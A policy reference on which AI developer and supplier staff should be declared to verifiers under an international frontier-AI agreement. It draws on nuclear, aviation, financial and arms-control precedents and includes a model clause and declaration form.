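One of the best-known leaks of nuclear technology came from a subcontractor. In the early 1970s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were jointly developing gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed. The Dutch partner subcontracted some of its research to FDO, an engineering firm in Amsterdam. In 1972 FDO hired Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had just finished a doctorate in Belgium.

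Although Khan was not one of the centrifuge's leading designers, he spoke German and Dutch, and in 1974 he spent 16 days translating German design documents at the enrichment plant in Almelo. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 and was soon running its enrichment programme, using designs he had taken and his knowledge of the companies that supplied the parts. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

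A declaration of the enrichment company's own employees would not have mentioned Khan. One that covered everyone with access to the designs would have included him as an FDO employee, and Britain and West Germany would have had reason to ask why he had gone. But another warning might not have been enough. Frits Veerman, a photographer at FDO, had seen centrifuge drawings at Khan's home and reported his suspicions, to little effect, and he later lost his job. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan because it wanted to watch him.

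In the late 1980s, Iraq's centrifuge programme got designs and advice from several former specialists at MAN Technologie, a Munich engineering firm that had helped to develop centrifuges for the German side of the same three-country project. They included Bruno Stemmler, Walter Busse and Karl-Heinz Schaab. Schaab also supplied carbon-fibre parts. With their help, Iraq had tested a prototype by 1990. Its invasion of Kuwait that year led to the war that ended the programme. A German court convicted Schaab of treason in 1999.

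Like the ASML veterans in Shenzhen, these former employees would not have appeared on a list of current staff. They had also worked for a contractor to the enrichment programme, so the rule would have had to cover suppliers' former staff, the group a company is least likely to keep track of.

How long former staff should stay on a list depends on how quickly their knowledge ages. Iran was still installing centrifuges based on 1970s designs in the 2000s. A 2026 specification for chatbot training data may be of little use by 2028, because developers will have moved on to other methods, so two years might be enough for a labelling vendor's project leads. Knowledge of how to make large clusters work lasts longer, and an agency engineer who has it should stay on the list as long as the developer's own engineers do.

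### How far down the chain to go

Suppliers have suppliers of their own. One of the workers in Dzieza's article answered an advertisement by a company called Crossing Hurdles, which sent her to Mercor, which sold her work to a developer whose name she never learned. A rule that covered only firms with a direct contract with the developer would include Mercor but not Crossing Hurdles, while one that covered every firm further down would also include Crossing Hurdles's payroll company and probably the makers of its software.

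American aviation law selects workers for drug testing by the work they do, whoever employs them. A Federal Aviation Administration rule, 14 CFR Part 120, requires drug tests for anyone who does safety-sensitive work for an airline, and lists the functions that count, such as flying, dispatching and maintaining aircraft. It covers people who perform them directly or by contract, "including by subcontract at any tier", and includes part-time workers, helpers and trainees. The rule therefore covers a mechanic who repairs an engine part for a subcontractor's subcontractor, but not a cleaner in the same hangar or a factory worker who makes a new part.

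The airline is not excused if it doesn't know about its subcontractors. It may use an outside mechanic only if he is in its own testing programme or in one that his employer runs under the same federal rules. For AI, domestic law could bar a developer from giving certain work to a firm that has not reported its people to the government. The developer would write this requirement into its contracts, and the government would collect the names.

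Three functions would probably cover most of the suppliers' staff who matter:

- holding a developer's specifications for training data or environments made to order
- having access to an unreleased frontier model without its safeguards, or to its weights
- being able to change a developer's training code or systems

| Person | Connection to the developer | Function | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancer who grades answers | Contract with a vendor | None | Within the vendor's company entry |
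| Recruiter who finds labellers | Supplies the vendor | None | None |
| Vendor's project lead | Employee of the vendor | Specifications | Named |
| Freelance environment designer | Contract with a vendor's subcontractor | Specifications | Named |
| Tester with a version stripped of safeguards | Employee of a testing firm | Unreleased model | Named |
| Engineer from an agency | Employee of the agency | Training code | Named |
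| Embedded evaluator | Employee of an independent body | Depends on access | Named |
| Volunteer who maintains free software | None | None | None |

The test leaves out the recruiter and includes the freelance designer, although the designer may be further from the developer. It would also have included Khan, who worked at a subcontractor and held specifications. If ten developers each had 100 supplier staff who met the test (an assumed figure), declarations would grow by up to 1,000 names, about as many people as Luan thinks can train a frontier model. The number would be lower if the developers shared vendors.

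Declarations should leave out people like the maintainers of LiteLLM, a library that applications across the industry depend on. The hackers got in with one maintainer's credentials, but no developer had commissioned that maintainer's work. A list of everyone whose software a frontier developer uses would include many thousands of strangers, so this risk is better left to computer security.

Aviation functions are easier to recognise than AI ones, because a mechanic signs for each repair and a part is either new or repaired. An AI vendor could call a made-to-order environment a standard product to avoid reporting the people who designed it. The rules could sensibly presume that work is made to order if the developer chose the subject, the standard or the quantity before the vendor did it. Moving a developer's own staff to a vendor to evade the rules is a separate drafting problem.

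Contractors abroad are harder to cover. For many years the aviation rule exempted contractors who did their work outside the United States. In December 2024 the FAA extended it to foreign repair stations that maintain the aircraft of large American airlines, and gave them until December 2027 to comply. If a supplier's country were a member of an AI agreement, it could declare its own citizens' firms, so no other country would need to extend its law abroad. Only the developer's contract could require a supplier in a non-member country to report anyone.

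### Whether the law protects contractors who speak

A contractor included in a declaration may meet with the verifier, and what happens to her afterwards depends on where she lives and who pays her.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers at frontier developers who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A project lead at a labelling vendor would not qualify, and an embedded evaluator employed by a charity probably wouldn't either, even though the evaluator's entire job is to assess such risks. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

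The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 but Congress has not passed, would go further at federal level. It would protect independent contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and cover reports of security lapses that could let somebody steal advanced AI. The European Union already has the broadest rule of the three. Its whistleblower directive protects people who work under contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, and the EU's AI Act applies the directive to reports that a company has broken the act.

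None of these laws was written for reports to a foreign government or an international inspectorate. An American contractor who told a verifier about a secret training run might have no protection, and her employer could sue her for breach of contract. One agreement that Dzieza saw let Mercor's workers describe their work only in vague phrases such as "providing expertise in XYZ domain". A treaty on AI would have to require each state to make such clauses unenforceable against anyone who speaks to the verifier, whether or not that person is on the list. Article X of the draft by Scher and colleagues includes contractors among the whistleblowers it protects.

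Protection probably matters more to contractors than to the staff of large companies. A vendor can end a freelancer's contract without giving a reason, so nobody can prove retaliation. Most of the workers in Dzieza's article asked for a pseudonym, whereas only 13 per cent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample reported anonymously, though the two groups aren't comparable because famous cases are less likely to be anonymous. More than 30 people broke the spirit of their contracts to describe poor treatment to a reporter, which suggests that many labellers would talk to a verifier if they knew anything relevant.

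Many of the suppliers' workers also live abroad, beyond the reach of the developer's domestic law. Beri and Baker suggest offering foreign AI whistleblowers the S visa, which the United States gives to informants. This would help someone abroad who reports an American company and is willing to move to the United States. A labeller in China who reports a Chinese developer would instead need asylum from another member state and a way to leave China.

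## Support staff inside the AI developer

A frontier developer also employs people who neither train models nor run datacentres, such as lawyers, accountants, recruiters, press officers and office IT administrators. Most of them can be declared only as a headcount or left off the declaration. The exceptions are people with much wider access than their job titles suggest, such as an administrator who can open anyone's mailbox or an assistant who keeps the research chief's calendar. A state therefore has to check both duties and access before it can safely exclude someone.

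### Whom developers credit

Published credits are some evidence of which support staff a developer considers part of building a model. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), six of the role headings describe work outside research. They cover 39 people, about one in seven of the contributors whom Baker and colleagues counted. (Another 11 worked on launch partners and product operations.) Many of the 39 also appear under other headings:

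| Heading | People | Also credited for data, testing or engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Communications | 14 | 2 |
| Security and privacy engineering | 10 | 9 |
| Contracting, revenue, pricing and finance | 6 | 1 |
| Legal | 4 | 3 |
| System administration and on-call support | 3 | 2 |
| Compute allocation support | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 39 | 18 |

Nearly half of these people also did work closer to the model. Nine of the ten security engineers were among the 16 people whom OpenAI credited with discovering new capabilities, so they had probably used GPT-4 before its release. Two of the four lawyers also worked on the training data, and a third worked on privacy tests. A rule that excluded legal and security departments by title would have left out most of them. OpenAI also spelt one administrator's surname differently in two places, so a search for exact names would not have matched the two entries.

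OpenAI thanked its executive assistant, human resources, recruiting and operations teams without naming anyone. That is normal in a list of credits, but a declaration written the same way would not give a verifier the names of the recruiters, who know whom a new team has hired.

DeepSeek uses broader headings. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 31 people under data annotation and 18 under business and compliance, separately from researchers and engineers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists 27 and 24 under the same headings. Four names that were under annotation or research in 2024 are under business and compliance in 2025, but a verifier couldn't tell from the names alone whether they belong to the same people.

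*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists 48 people under business and compliance and has no annotation heading. None of the 27 annotators listed in 2025 appears under the same form of name, though one or two may be there under fuller names, since DeepSeek gives some people only initials. The others may have left, moved to a vendor or lost their credit. DeepSeek marked ten people as having left the team, but all of them were researchers or engineers. Human annotators still compared the new model's work with a competitor's, but DeepSeek didn't name them or their employer. If these lists were declarations, the verifier would need to ask what happened to the 27 annotators.

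A developer can also stop publishing individual credits. OpenAI listed only "OpenAI" as the author of its 2026 paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, according to *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the blog that the result was an achievement of the whole company. That may be a fair way to give credit, but nobody could compile a declaration from a credit that names no individuals.

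### What each job involves

Scher and colleagues list the violations that a protected whistleblower might report under their draft: concealed chips, undeclared datacentres, prohibited training or research, evasion of verification, and false declarations. The list is a convenient way to test what someone in a particular job could observe, by asking which of the five violations the job would reveal.

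System administrators have the widest access. Those who run a training cluster should be declared by name, as at a cloud company. Administrators of the office systems should also be named if they can read other people's messages, grant access to files or delete records, because they could remove evidence of a training run even though they can't start one. Helpdesk staff who repair laptops need only be included in a headcount, unless they can also open other people's accounts.

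The declaration needs only a count of security guards, as at a datacentre. Security engineers and investigators are far more important because they hold the access logs and know which employees the company suspects of leaking. A secret project inside a declared company would also need someone to decide who may enter its rooms and open its files, and that person's records would list nearly all the participants. The declaration should name the people who grant these permissions, even if they have never trained a model.

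Compute allocation support is easy to overlook because so few people do it. When managers rank 300 projects in a spreadsheet, somebody has to maintain the spreadsheet and tell teams how much compute they have received. These people don't decide the allocations, but they could tell a verifier about a project that received chips and never appeared in a declaration. Including them would add only two or three names per developer. Such jobs can also lead to more powerful ones. In 2023 OpenAI credited Peter Hoeschele with work on training data and deployment compute, and he later became central to Stargate.

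Lawyers see leases, data licences and the creation of new companies, all of which could reveal an undeclared datacentre. But in the United States and many other countries, a lawyer normally can't disclose a client's confidences, and the protection usually extends to paralegals. American law makes an exception when the client uses the advice to commit a crime, so whether a lawyer can testify may depend on whether breaking the agreement is a crime in the lawyer's own country. A headcount is enough for most of the legal department. The verifier can learn about the same contracts from procurement staff, who don't have a lawyer's duty of confidentiality.

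Finance and procurement staff see what the company buys and who asked for it. Scher suggests that states could use financial intelligence to detect chip rentals or hiring, and an accounts clerk sees many of the same payments, along with the purchase orders. If 4,000 chips went to a warehouse that isn't in the chip register, the clerk would have the delivery address. Clerks have no know-how, and usually only the approvers, who already have named entries, have any control. A careful violator would buy through another company, and the developer's clerks would then see nothing unusual. Declarations should name the leads who buy chips, datacentre space and power, and give a headcount for their colleagues.

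Recruiters learn about a new team before anyone has joined it. A verifier would have good reason to ask questions about a request to hire 30 engineers with large-cluster experience for a project nobody will describe. Recruiters also know which experts refused an offer and where they went instead. Declarations should name the recruiters who hire for frontier research, but can give only a headcount for others, such as those who recruit accountants.

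Personnel declarations should also name human resources and compliance staff, even if they know nothing about chips. They will probably compile the developer's part of the declaration, so they are the best witnesses if someone tells them to leave out a name.

Executive assistants have neither know-how nor control, but they often observe a great deal because they arrange meetings and travel, and some take minutes. An assistant who booked six trips to the same remote town for the head of infrastructure would know about the trips, even if she didn't understand their purpose. The simplest rule is to name an assistant whenever the declaration names the manager. If ten developers declared a total of 300 to 500 managers and two managers typically shared an assistant, this would add 150 to 250 names.

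Communications staff are the largest of OpenAI's six groups, but they have the weakest case for inclusion. They usually learn about a model shortly before its launch, and a secret model has no launch, so most can be left out. Two of OpenAI's 14 communications staff also helped to test GPT-4 or assess its effects, and declarations should include people like them because they had access to the model.

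Facilities staff clean, cook, move desks and run reception. In an ordinary office they see nothing a verifier needs. But if a company gives one floor its own locks and a separate entrance, the facilities manager knows when that happened and how many desks are on that floor. For the declaration, a count of the facilities staff who work inside restricted areas is enough.

Some developers also employ annotators directly, as DeepSeek apparently did. Unlike a vendor's annotators, they know which company the work is for, so they are somewhat better witnesses. Declaring their number is still enough, except for those who write the specifications.

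| Job | Know-how | Control | Observation | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System administrators | Sometimes | Over accounts and records | High | Named if they can open others' accounts or alter records, otherwise counted |
| Security engineers and investigators | Often | Over who gets access | High | Named |
| Guards | No | No | Entrances only | Counted |
| Compute allocation support | Little | No | High | Named |
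| Lawyers | No | Rarely | High, but often confidential | Counted |
| Finance and procurement | No | Above approval limits | Purchases | Named for chips, sites and power, otherwise counted |
| Recruiters | No | No | New teams | Named for frontier research, otherwise counted |
| Compilers of the declaration | No | Over its contents | False declarations | Named |
| Executive assistants | No | No | High | Named with their manager |
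| Communications | Rarely | No | Low | None, unless they have special access |
| Facilities staff | No | No | Restricted areas only | Counted there, otherwise none |
| In-house annotators | Little | No | Data orders | Counted, or named if they write specifications |

### A machinist, a technician and an administrator

A list of scientists would have missed several people in the history of secret programmes, including David Greenglass, an American army machinist without a science degree. From 1944 he worked at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory, in a workshop that made moulds for the explosives used to compress the bomb's plutonium core. In 1945 he passed sketches and notes to a Soviet courier and to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. He later pleaded guilty and received a 15-year sentence.

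Greenglass's sketches of the bomb were crude. Soviet intelligence got much better information from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the same laboratory, so anyone who cares mainly about know-how is right to start with scientists. But Greenglass had enough access to describe a central part of the design, which few people would expect of a machinist.

Mordechai Vanunu is closer to the kind of witness a verifier wants. He was a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona from the late 1970s until 1985 and secretly photographed an underground plant that separated plutonium. *The Sunday Times* published his account in October 1986, a few days after Israeli agents had lured him to Rome and abducted him. He spent 18 years in prison.

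American experts visited Dimona several times in the 1960s without finding the underground plant, which a night-shift technician could have told them about. But Vanunu spoke only after about nine years at the site and after losing his job, when a list of current staff would no longer have included him.

Edward Snowden changed employers and job titles shortly before he revealed the US National Security Agency's surveillance programmes in 2013. He had been a system administrator for the agency, employed by Dell, and then spent less than three months as an infrastructure analyst at another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton. According to an agency memo that NBC News reported in 2014, a colleague typed his own password into Snowden's computer, which gave Snowden access that his own account lacked. Snowden has denied tricking colleagues out of their passwords.

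After the disclosures, the agency's director said it would cut about 90 per cent of its roughly 1,000 system administrators and automate their work. An AI developer that did the same would have fewer people who could steal a model, but also fewer who could report a secret run.

These cases show that people with modest job titles can know secrets, but not how often such people reveal them, or whether they are more or less likely to do so than scientists. Each man is famous because he passed on or revealed secrets, while thousands of machinists, technicians and administrators on similar programmes did not.

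Personnel security specialists Martin and Mercer (2025) similarly observe in *I'm Sorry Dave* that insiders typically acquire more access than their role gives them. They define a human insider as someone who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and trust as something an organisation extends by granting access. Their observation also comes from known cases, but it is a good reason not to rely on job descriptions.

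### Two ways to leave people out

A declaration still has to exclude some staff, or it would include many irrelevant people, such as caterers. British financial regulation offers a model for excluding people by role. The conduct rules of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set basic standards of behaviour for most employees of banks and other financial firms. The FCA exempts people in a fixed list of ancillary roles, including receptionists, switchboard operators, post room and print room staff, cleaners, drivers, security guards, personal assistants and IT helpdesk staff.

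The exemption applies only to an employee who "only performs functions" within those roles, so a receptionist who also sells pensions has to follow the rules, whatever her job title. An AI agreement could copy this wording almost exactly to guard against misleading titles.

A declaration scheme for frontier AI personnel couldn't copy the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) list of exempt staff unchanged. The FCA wants to protect customers and markets from bad conduct, and a personal assistant has few chances to harm either. A verifier also cares about what the assistant sees, so personal assistants, security guards and some IT staff would have to come off the list before it could work for AI.

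When the US Commerce Department restricted American support for advanced chip production in China in October 2022, it based the restrictions on what people do. According to an account of its guidance in the National Law Review, the restrictions cover people who authorise shipments of certain items, deliver them, or service them. They do not cover administrative or clerical work, such as arranging shipment or preparing financial documents, or otherwise carrying out someone else's decision. The department revised the rules a year later.

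This is a good test of control because the restrictions cover a logistics manager who approves a shipment but not one who only books the lorry. Another advantage is that it does not always depend on what people know. For some equipment, an American needs a licence even without knowing whether the plant makes advanced chips. An inspector can check who serviced a machine much more easily than what that person knew.

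But the guidance excludes the people who would be useful for observation. A clerk who arranges shipments knows where the chips went. It makes sense not to punish her for a decision she didn't make, but a verifier looking for concealed chips would want to meet her.

Combining the two models gives a safer rule: a developer could leave someone out only if all of that person's duties are on an agreed list of ancillary work and the person has no sensitive access. Sensitive access would mean entry to restricted areas, administrator rights, access to records of chip allocation or purchases, or access to unreleased models beyond ordinary use. The developer would check badge and account records from the past year, because a job description would miss access the person gained later.

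Under this rule, a receptionist in an ordinary office is not declared unless she also issues badges for the locked research floor. Greenglass worked inside the laboratory's restricted area, so he would have been declared even if the agreed list of exempt jobs had included machinists. Vanunu would also have been declared, as would Snowden under either of his job titles.

As with job records, the people who keep the access records could alter them, which is another reason to name those people. A violator could also give someone access for one afternoon and remove it before the developer draws up its list, so the records should cover the whole year.

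If a developer has an open culture in which every employee can read most internal documents and try unreleased models, a loose definition of access would put the whole company on the list, including kitchen staff. The definition should therefore cover access to a few specific things, not general access to the company's internal network. A developer could then shorten its declaration by letting fewer people see the allocation records. This would be sensible security anyway, but it would also leave fewer employees able to notice a secret run, which would give a developer planning one a reason to do it.

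A press officer or cook not on the list could still report a hidden project, because the draft by Scher and colleagues would void any contract term that limits protected disclosures.

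## Writing the coverage rule and the declaration form

A job title is a poor basis for a treaty obligation because an employer can easily change it. A coverage rule can instead describe what people do and what they have access to, so that it covers a contractor whose password gives him broad access even if nobody anticipated his title. The text also has to specify when the state draws up its list, how it reports changes, and when it removes people.

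### A model clause

No published draft contains a rule of this kind. The clause below is this reference's own, and its numbers are guesses.

> 1. Each state shall declare every person on its territory who performs a function in Schedule A for a frontier AI developer, public or private, or who has access listed there. This applies whatever the person's title, employer or contract, and at any tier of the supply chain.
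> 2. A person performs a function if they carry it out in fact, alone or with others, personally or by instructing other people or AI systems.
> 3. Each state shall declare the number of people in Schedule B and the names of the supplier companies in Schedule C. Employers of people in Schedule B shall keep a sealed roster of them and produce for interview anyone the verifier selects.
> 4. A state may leave a person out only if all their duties are on the agreed list of ancillary work and they had no sensitive access in the past 12 months.
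> 5. A person stays in Schedule A for 24 months after the function or access ends, or for 60 months if they know how to run large clusters. The same periods apply to people whose function or access ended before this agreement entered into force.
> 6. While the verifier and the state disagree about whether a schedule covers a person, the state shall list that person.
> 7. The verifier shall use a declaration only to check compliance with this agreement, and shall not pass it on without the declaring state's consent.

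Schedule A, the named entries, would cover anyone who does or has one of the following:

- approves, reserves or withholds chips, money or staff for runs above an agreed size
- holds lasting administrator rights over a training cluster, other people's accounts, or the records of access and chip allocation
- can change a developer's training code or systems, or has made a very large cluster work as one machine
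- holds a developer's specifications for made-to-order training data or environments
- has access to model weights, or to an unreleased frontier model without its safeguards
- has employee-level access for more than 30 days in any 12 months without being an employee
- recruits for frontier research, keeps the diary of someone who approves runs, or compiles the declaration

Schedule B would cover datacentre technicians, guards, power engineers, most finance and legal staff, and facilities staff in restricted areas. Schedule C would cover labelling vendors, testing firms, staffing agencies, builders, chip suppliers and foreign hosts. A company can appear in Schedule C while a few of its people appear in Schedule A.

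| Schedule | Fields on the form |
|---|---|
| A: named | Person number; name; role in one plain sentence; employer, and whoever pays; every developer served; function or access, with dates; site; previous and next employer; date the person was told how to report a violation |
| B: counted | Site; role; people present on the reference date; highest number since the last report; how many work for an agency; how many joined and left; one figure for all staff whom the state left out |
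| C: company | Legal name and owners; developers served; what it supplies; project codenames; countries where the work happens; approximate workforce; subcontractors with a Schedule A function; the officer who must produce staff |

Each person would keep the same person number when changing employers. Readers could also use it to tell whether two names refer to the same person. OpenAI's credits spell one surname in two ways, and DeepSeek's leave it unclear whether an initial and a full name belong to the same annotator.

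The other fields come mainly from nuclear accounting. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the inventory that a nuclear facility must send to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The inventory lists the type of material, the quantity, the exact location, the physical form and any change since the last report. Krawec adapts it to datacentre hardware, but the fields suit people almost as well if "form" means the kind of contract. The date when someone learned how to report a violation comes from a measure in Scher's catalogue, under which officials would explain the rules and the whistleblowing channels to high-risk researchers.

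On the reference date, the employer makes the sealed roster in paragraph 3 by writing a numbered list of everyone it counts. It adds random digits to each line, computes a cryptographic fingerprint of each result, and gives the fingerprints to the verifier. Without the random digits, anyone could recover the names by fingerprinting a telephone directory and looking for matches. Later the verifier picks lines, for example 14, 203 and 377. The employer discloses those lines, and the verifier checks that they match the fingerprints. The employer can't swap an awkward witness for a reliable one after the choice, and the verifier never sees the other names. The seal doesn't prove that the roster was complete. Scher mentions a similar signed ledger for developers' software code.

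The listed functions will go out of date faster than the rest of the text. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) point out that the Chemical Weapons Convention's 1997 protocols still largely hold because chemical weapons have hardly changed, whereas AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. It would make sense to let a technical body amend the schedules without reopening the treaty. The draft by Scher and colleagues already lets a technical body revise its definitions of restricted research, subject to a veto by the United States or China.

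### Two precedents for counting people

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and its members try to reassure each other with annual forms. On Form A, reproduced in the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Revised forms for the submission of the Confidence-Building Measures*, a state describes each main facility in its biological defence programme. The state gives the total number of personnel and divides it into military and civilian, then into scientists, engineers, technicians, and administrative and support staff. It also says whether contractors work there and, if so, roughly how many.

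So governments have accepted for years that support staff and contractors belong in a declaration about sensitive research. The form has no field for a list of staff, but it has one for the facility's publications and their authors, so some of the scientists are named anyway.

Its treatment of contractors shows a problem for drafters to avoid. Total staff includes people "contracted full time for more than six months", but the contractor question has no such threshold. A state could reasonably count the same engineer in both figures, and a half-time contractor would be missing from the total. Schedule B avoids this by asking for one total and then for the agency staff within it.

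The form also lets a state tick a box marked "nothing new to declare" and give the year of its last full answer. That saves effort where little changes, but a state would have something new to declare if a datacentre replaced half its technicians in a year, even if the total number stayed the same.

It is doubtful how well the forms work. *BWC confidence building measures*, which draws on interviews with 53 experts, 38 of them from national delegations, lists low participation, doubts about completeness and accuracy, little analysis of the submissions, and restricted access to many of them. Better questions on the form would not fix most of these problems, and states that face no consequences for failing to submit or for making errors will be careless with any form.

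The second precedent combined declarations with limits on personnel. In July 1992, 29 states agreed on CFE-1A, a supplement to the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which had capped tanks and other heavy weapons. OSCE's *Concluding Act of the Negotiation on Personnel Strength of Conventional Armed Forces* (1992) sets a ceiling on each state's land-based military personnel in Europe, such as 1,450,000 for Russia and 250,000 for the United States. The commitment is political, not legally binding. Each year, states report their totals and, for land and air forces, the number in each unit down to the brigade, regiment or air wing, with the unit's map coordinates.

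CFE-1A excludes three groups from its ceilings: internal security organisations, personnel in transit for up to seven days, and people serving under United Nations command. Its categories also cover only military personnel, not civilian employees, and include sailors only if they belong to certain land-based units. An AI declaration with the same scope would omit most of the witnesses it needs, because cloud technicians and vendors' staff are the equivalents of those civilian employees.

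A state must still report how many people serve in its armed internal security forces, region by region, and how many serve under the United Nations, even though the ceiling excludes both groups. That is why the last field in Schedule B is a single figure for everyone the state left out. A developer may omit its press office and its cooks, but if the omitted group grew from 900 to 1,300 in a year when the company launched nothing, the verifier could ask why.

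States report the *authorised* strength of each unit, meaning its number of posts, which only approximates the number of people serving. Posts are easy to check against budgets but are a bad measure for AI sites, where a hall with 40 posts might have 25 people in it or, during a secret run, 60. Schedule B therefore covers people rather than posts.

When inspectors arrive at a site under CFE-1A, the host tells them how many people currently serve in the units there. If the number differs from the last declaration, the host must explain the difference. This modest right makes even a crude count useful, because the host has to account for any discrepancy to inspectors who can look around the site. The agreement also provides that receiving a state's figures does not imply accepting them. An AI agreement should copy that provision, or a state could later claim that the verifier had approved its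 list.

### Reference dates and changes

Under the biological convention, states report by 15 April on the previous calendar year, and a late form is better than none, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit*. Under CFE-1A, states report on 15 December the numbers that will apply on 1 January. Everyone knows both dates in advance. This matters little for an army but a good deal for a team of 30, which could avoid being counted by spending the first week of January elsewhere.

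A better method is to let the verifier choose the date afterwards. Once a quarter, it would name a day in the previous three months, and each employer would use its payroll, badge and account records to report who held which function that day. An employer that wanted to hide a team would have to keep it off those records every day. Quarterly reports would also match the 90-day updates of the chip register in the draft by Scher and colleagues, so the verifier could compare people and machines at the same sites. This pace has some precedent. Krawec notes that states may volunteer information to the nuclear agency monthly or quarterly, even though their formal reports are due only once a year.

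If somebody new becomes able to start a large run, the state should report the name within a week instead of waiting for the quarterly report. For counted staff, the rule could follow CFE-1A, which requires 42 days' notice before a permanent increase of 1,000 or more people in a brigade, or 500 in an air wing. The AI equivalent might be a 25 percent increase in a site's permanent staff. Advance notice is reasonable for moves an employer plans, such as transferring a whole team, but not for resignations, which an employer can't report 42 days ahead.

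A drop in personnel matters more at a developer than in an army. The other side usually wants a brigade to have fewer soldiers, but 20 cluster engineers missing from one company could be working at a site that no state has declared.

### Leavers

The periods in paragraph 5 are debatable, especially the five years for someone who can run a very large cluster, which is only an estimate. CFE-1A offers a model with a shorter period. When a state moves a unit out of the forces subject to limits, the unit's personnel still count toward the ceiling until the following year's annual exchange. The state must give 42 days' notice before it stops counting them and must supply information supporting the exclusion if another state asks for it.

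A leaver's entry should require only one short conversation a year and the name of the new employer. If the leaver moves to another member state, that state takes over the entry under the same person number.

Departures will be highest at the start. Scher informally estimates that a ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. Scher calls the figure speculative, and effort isn't the same as headcount, but if it's even roughly right, most of the people with the relevant know-how will have left the field by the first declaration. A rule that covered only people who leave after the agreement enters into force would miss nearly all of them, and a state could evade it by dismissing a whole laboratory's staff the day before. Paragraph 5 therefore covers people who left before entry into force.

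The number of leavers on the list should level off later. If a developer has 126 people in Schedule A, a fifth leave each year and each leaver stays listed for two years, the list will include about 50 leavers at any time.

### Part-time work and people with several developers

Thresholds based on full-time work are easy to avoid. CFE-1A counts a reservist only after a *continuous* period of more than 90 days, so someone who served two 80-day periods a week apart would not count. Schedule A instead adds up days over 12 months. The most sensitive functions have no minimum, because an administrator who works one day a week can still delete records.

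The form should also count people rather than full-time equivalents, which would count two half-time guards as one even though each is a separate witness to different nights. Full-time equivalents can also produce fractions. Soviet and American negotiators had a similar problem in 1991, when a rule requiring the destruction or conversion of 50 per cent of 933 tanks came to 466.5. The Soviet side called half a tank "absurd", according to *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, and they settled on 467.

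Someone who works for several developers needs one entry that names all of them. Each developer would report its own part, and the state would merge the parts by person number. If the developers are in rival states, only the verifier can match the entries. If the verifier is simply the other government, neither side can match them without handing over its list.

Shared buildings cause the opposite problem. On the biological form, a shared facility reports only the part that works on biological defence. If a cloud company with 200 technicians hosted two AI developers and followed that approach, each technician might appear twice, each developer might declare half of them, or a technician who mostly looked after a bank's servers might be left out. It is simpler for the host to report the whole site once and name the developers it serves.

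An undeclared second job is much harder to find. Companies already use network activity and badge records to look for employees who secretly work elsewhere, and Scher mentions that inspectors could draw on these methods. Inspectors could find someone who neglects the first job this way, but they would probably miss a diligent engineer who advises a hidden team at weekends.

### Evasion, and the wording that meets it

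The easiest way to evade the rule is to change someone's title. A developer could make its head of infrastructure a "special adviser", or declare a figurehead who signs whatever the adviser sends. The words "carry it out in fact" in paragraph 2 cover people whatever their title, but someone still has to establish who performs the function. A presumption would help. If a person's approval appears in the chip allocation records, or colleagues wait for that person's decision, the agreement could presume that the person performs the function until the state shows otherwise. Scher and colleagues' draft also uses a presumption, treating unauthorised AI development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says it was for.

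*Moving staff to a vendor* has a close military precedent. When 22 states signed the CFE treaty in November 1990, they exchanged figures for their tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. The Soviet Union left out more than 6,000 items that it had placed in naval infantry, coastal defence, civil defence and similar bodies, arguing that the treaty's counting rules didn't apply to them. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that it had transferred three army divisions, with their weapons, to such bodies. Some Pentagon officials called this "plain old chiseling", while other American officials thought the Soviet general staff was making a point about navies, which the treaty excluded at Washington's insistence.

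The dispute over categories was harder to settle than the dispute over numbers. *Over my dead body!*, a history of the treaty, recounts that the Americans had also suspected a much larger discrepancy in the Soviet data, of 20,000 to 40,000 items. In January 1991 their intelligence agencies reduced the estimate to between 2,000 and 3,000, and the issue faded. The Soviet high command still insisted that moving the divisions was legitimate. No intelligence estimate could refute that claim, because nobody disputed where the tanks were.

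Moscow gave way in June 1991. According to the *Analysis*, it agreed to cut its holdings by 3,738 tanks, armoured vehicles and guns, the number its naval infantry and coastal defence units held, without having to concede that its reading of the treaty was wrong. The settlement also made clear that weapons of the types the treaty limits count "regardless of subordination", meaning whichever organisation holds them. CFE-1A, which followed a year later, covers the personnel of any land-based naval unit that holds tanks.

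The words "whatever the person's title, employer or contract" in paragraph 1 do the same for people. Suppose a developer moves 40 cluster engineers to a newly founded supplier on 20 December, and they keep their desks and passwords. They still perform the function, so they stay in Schedule A with the new employer's name. If the developer claims that they now do something else, paragraph 5 keeps them listed for five years. Schedule C, which lists the supplier's owners, would show who founded it.

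The Soviet case took almost seven months to resolve, even though 21 signatories were on one side and one on the other. A developer could finish a training run in half that time, so paragraph 6 keeps disputed people on the list until the dispute is resolved. A verifier could abuse this rule by disputing everyone, so the agreement would need to cap the number of open disputes or give each one a deadline.

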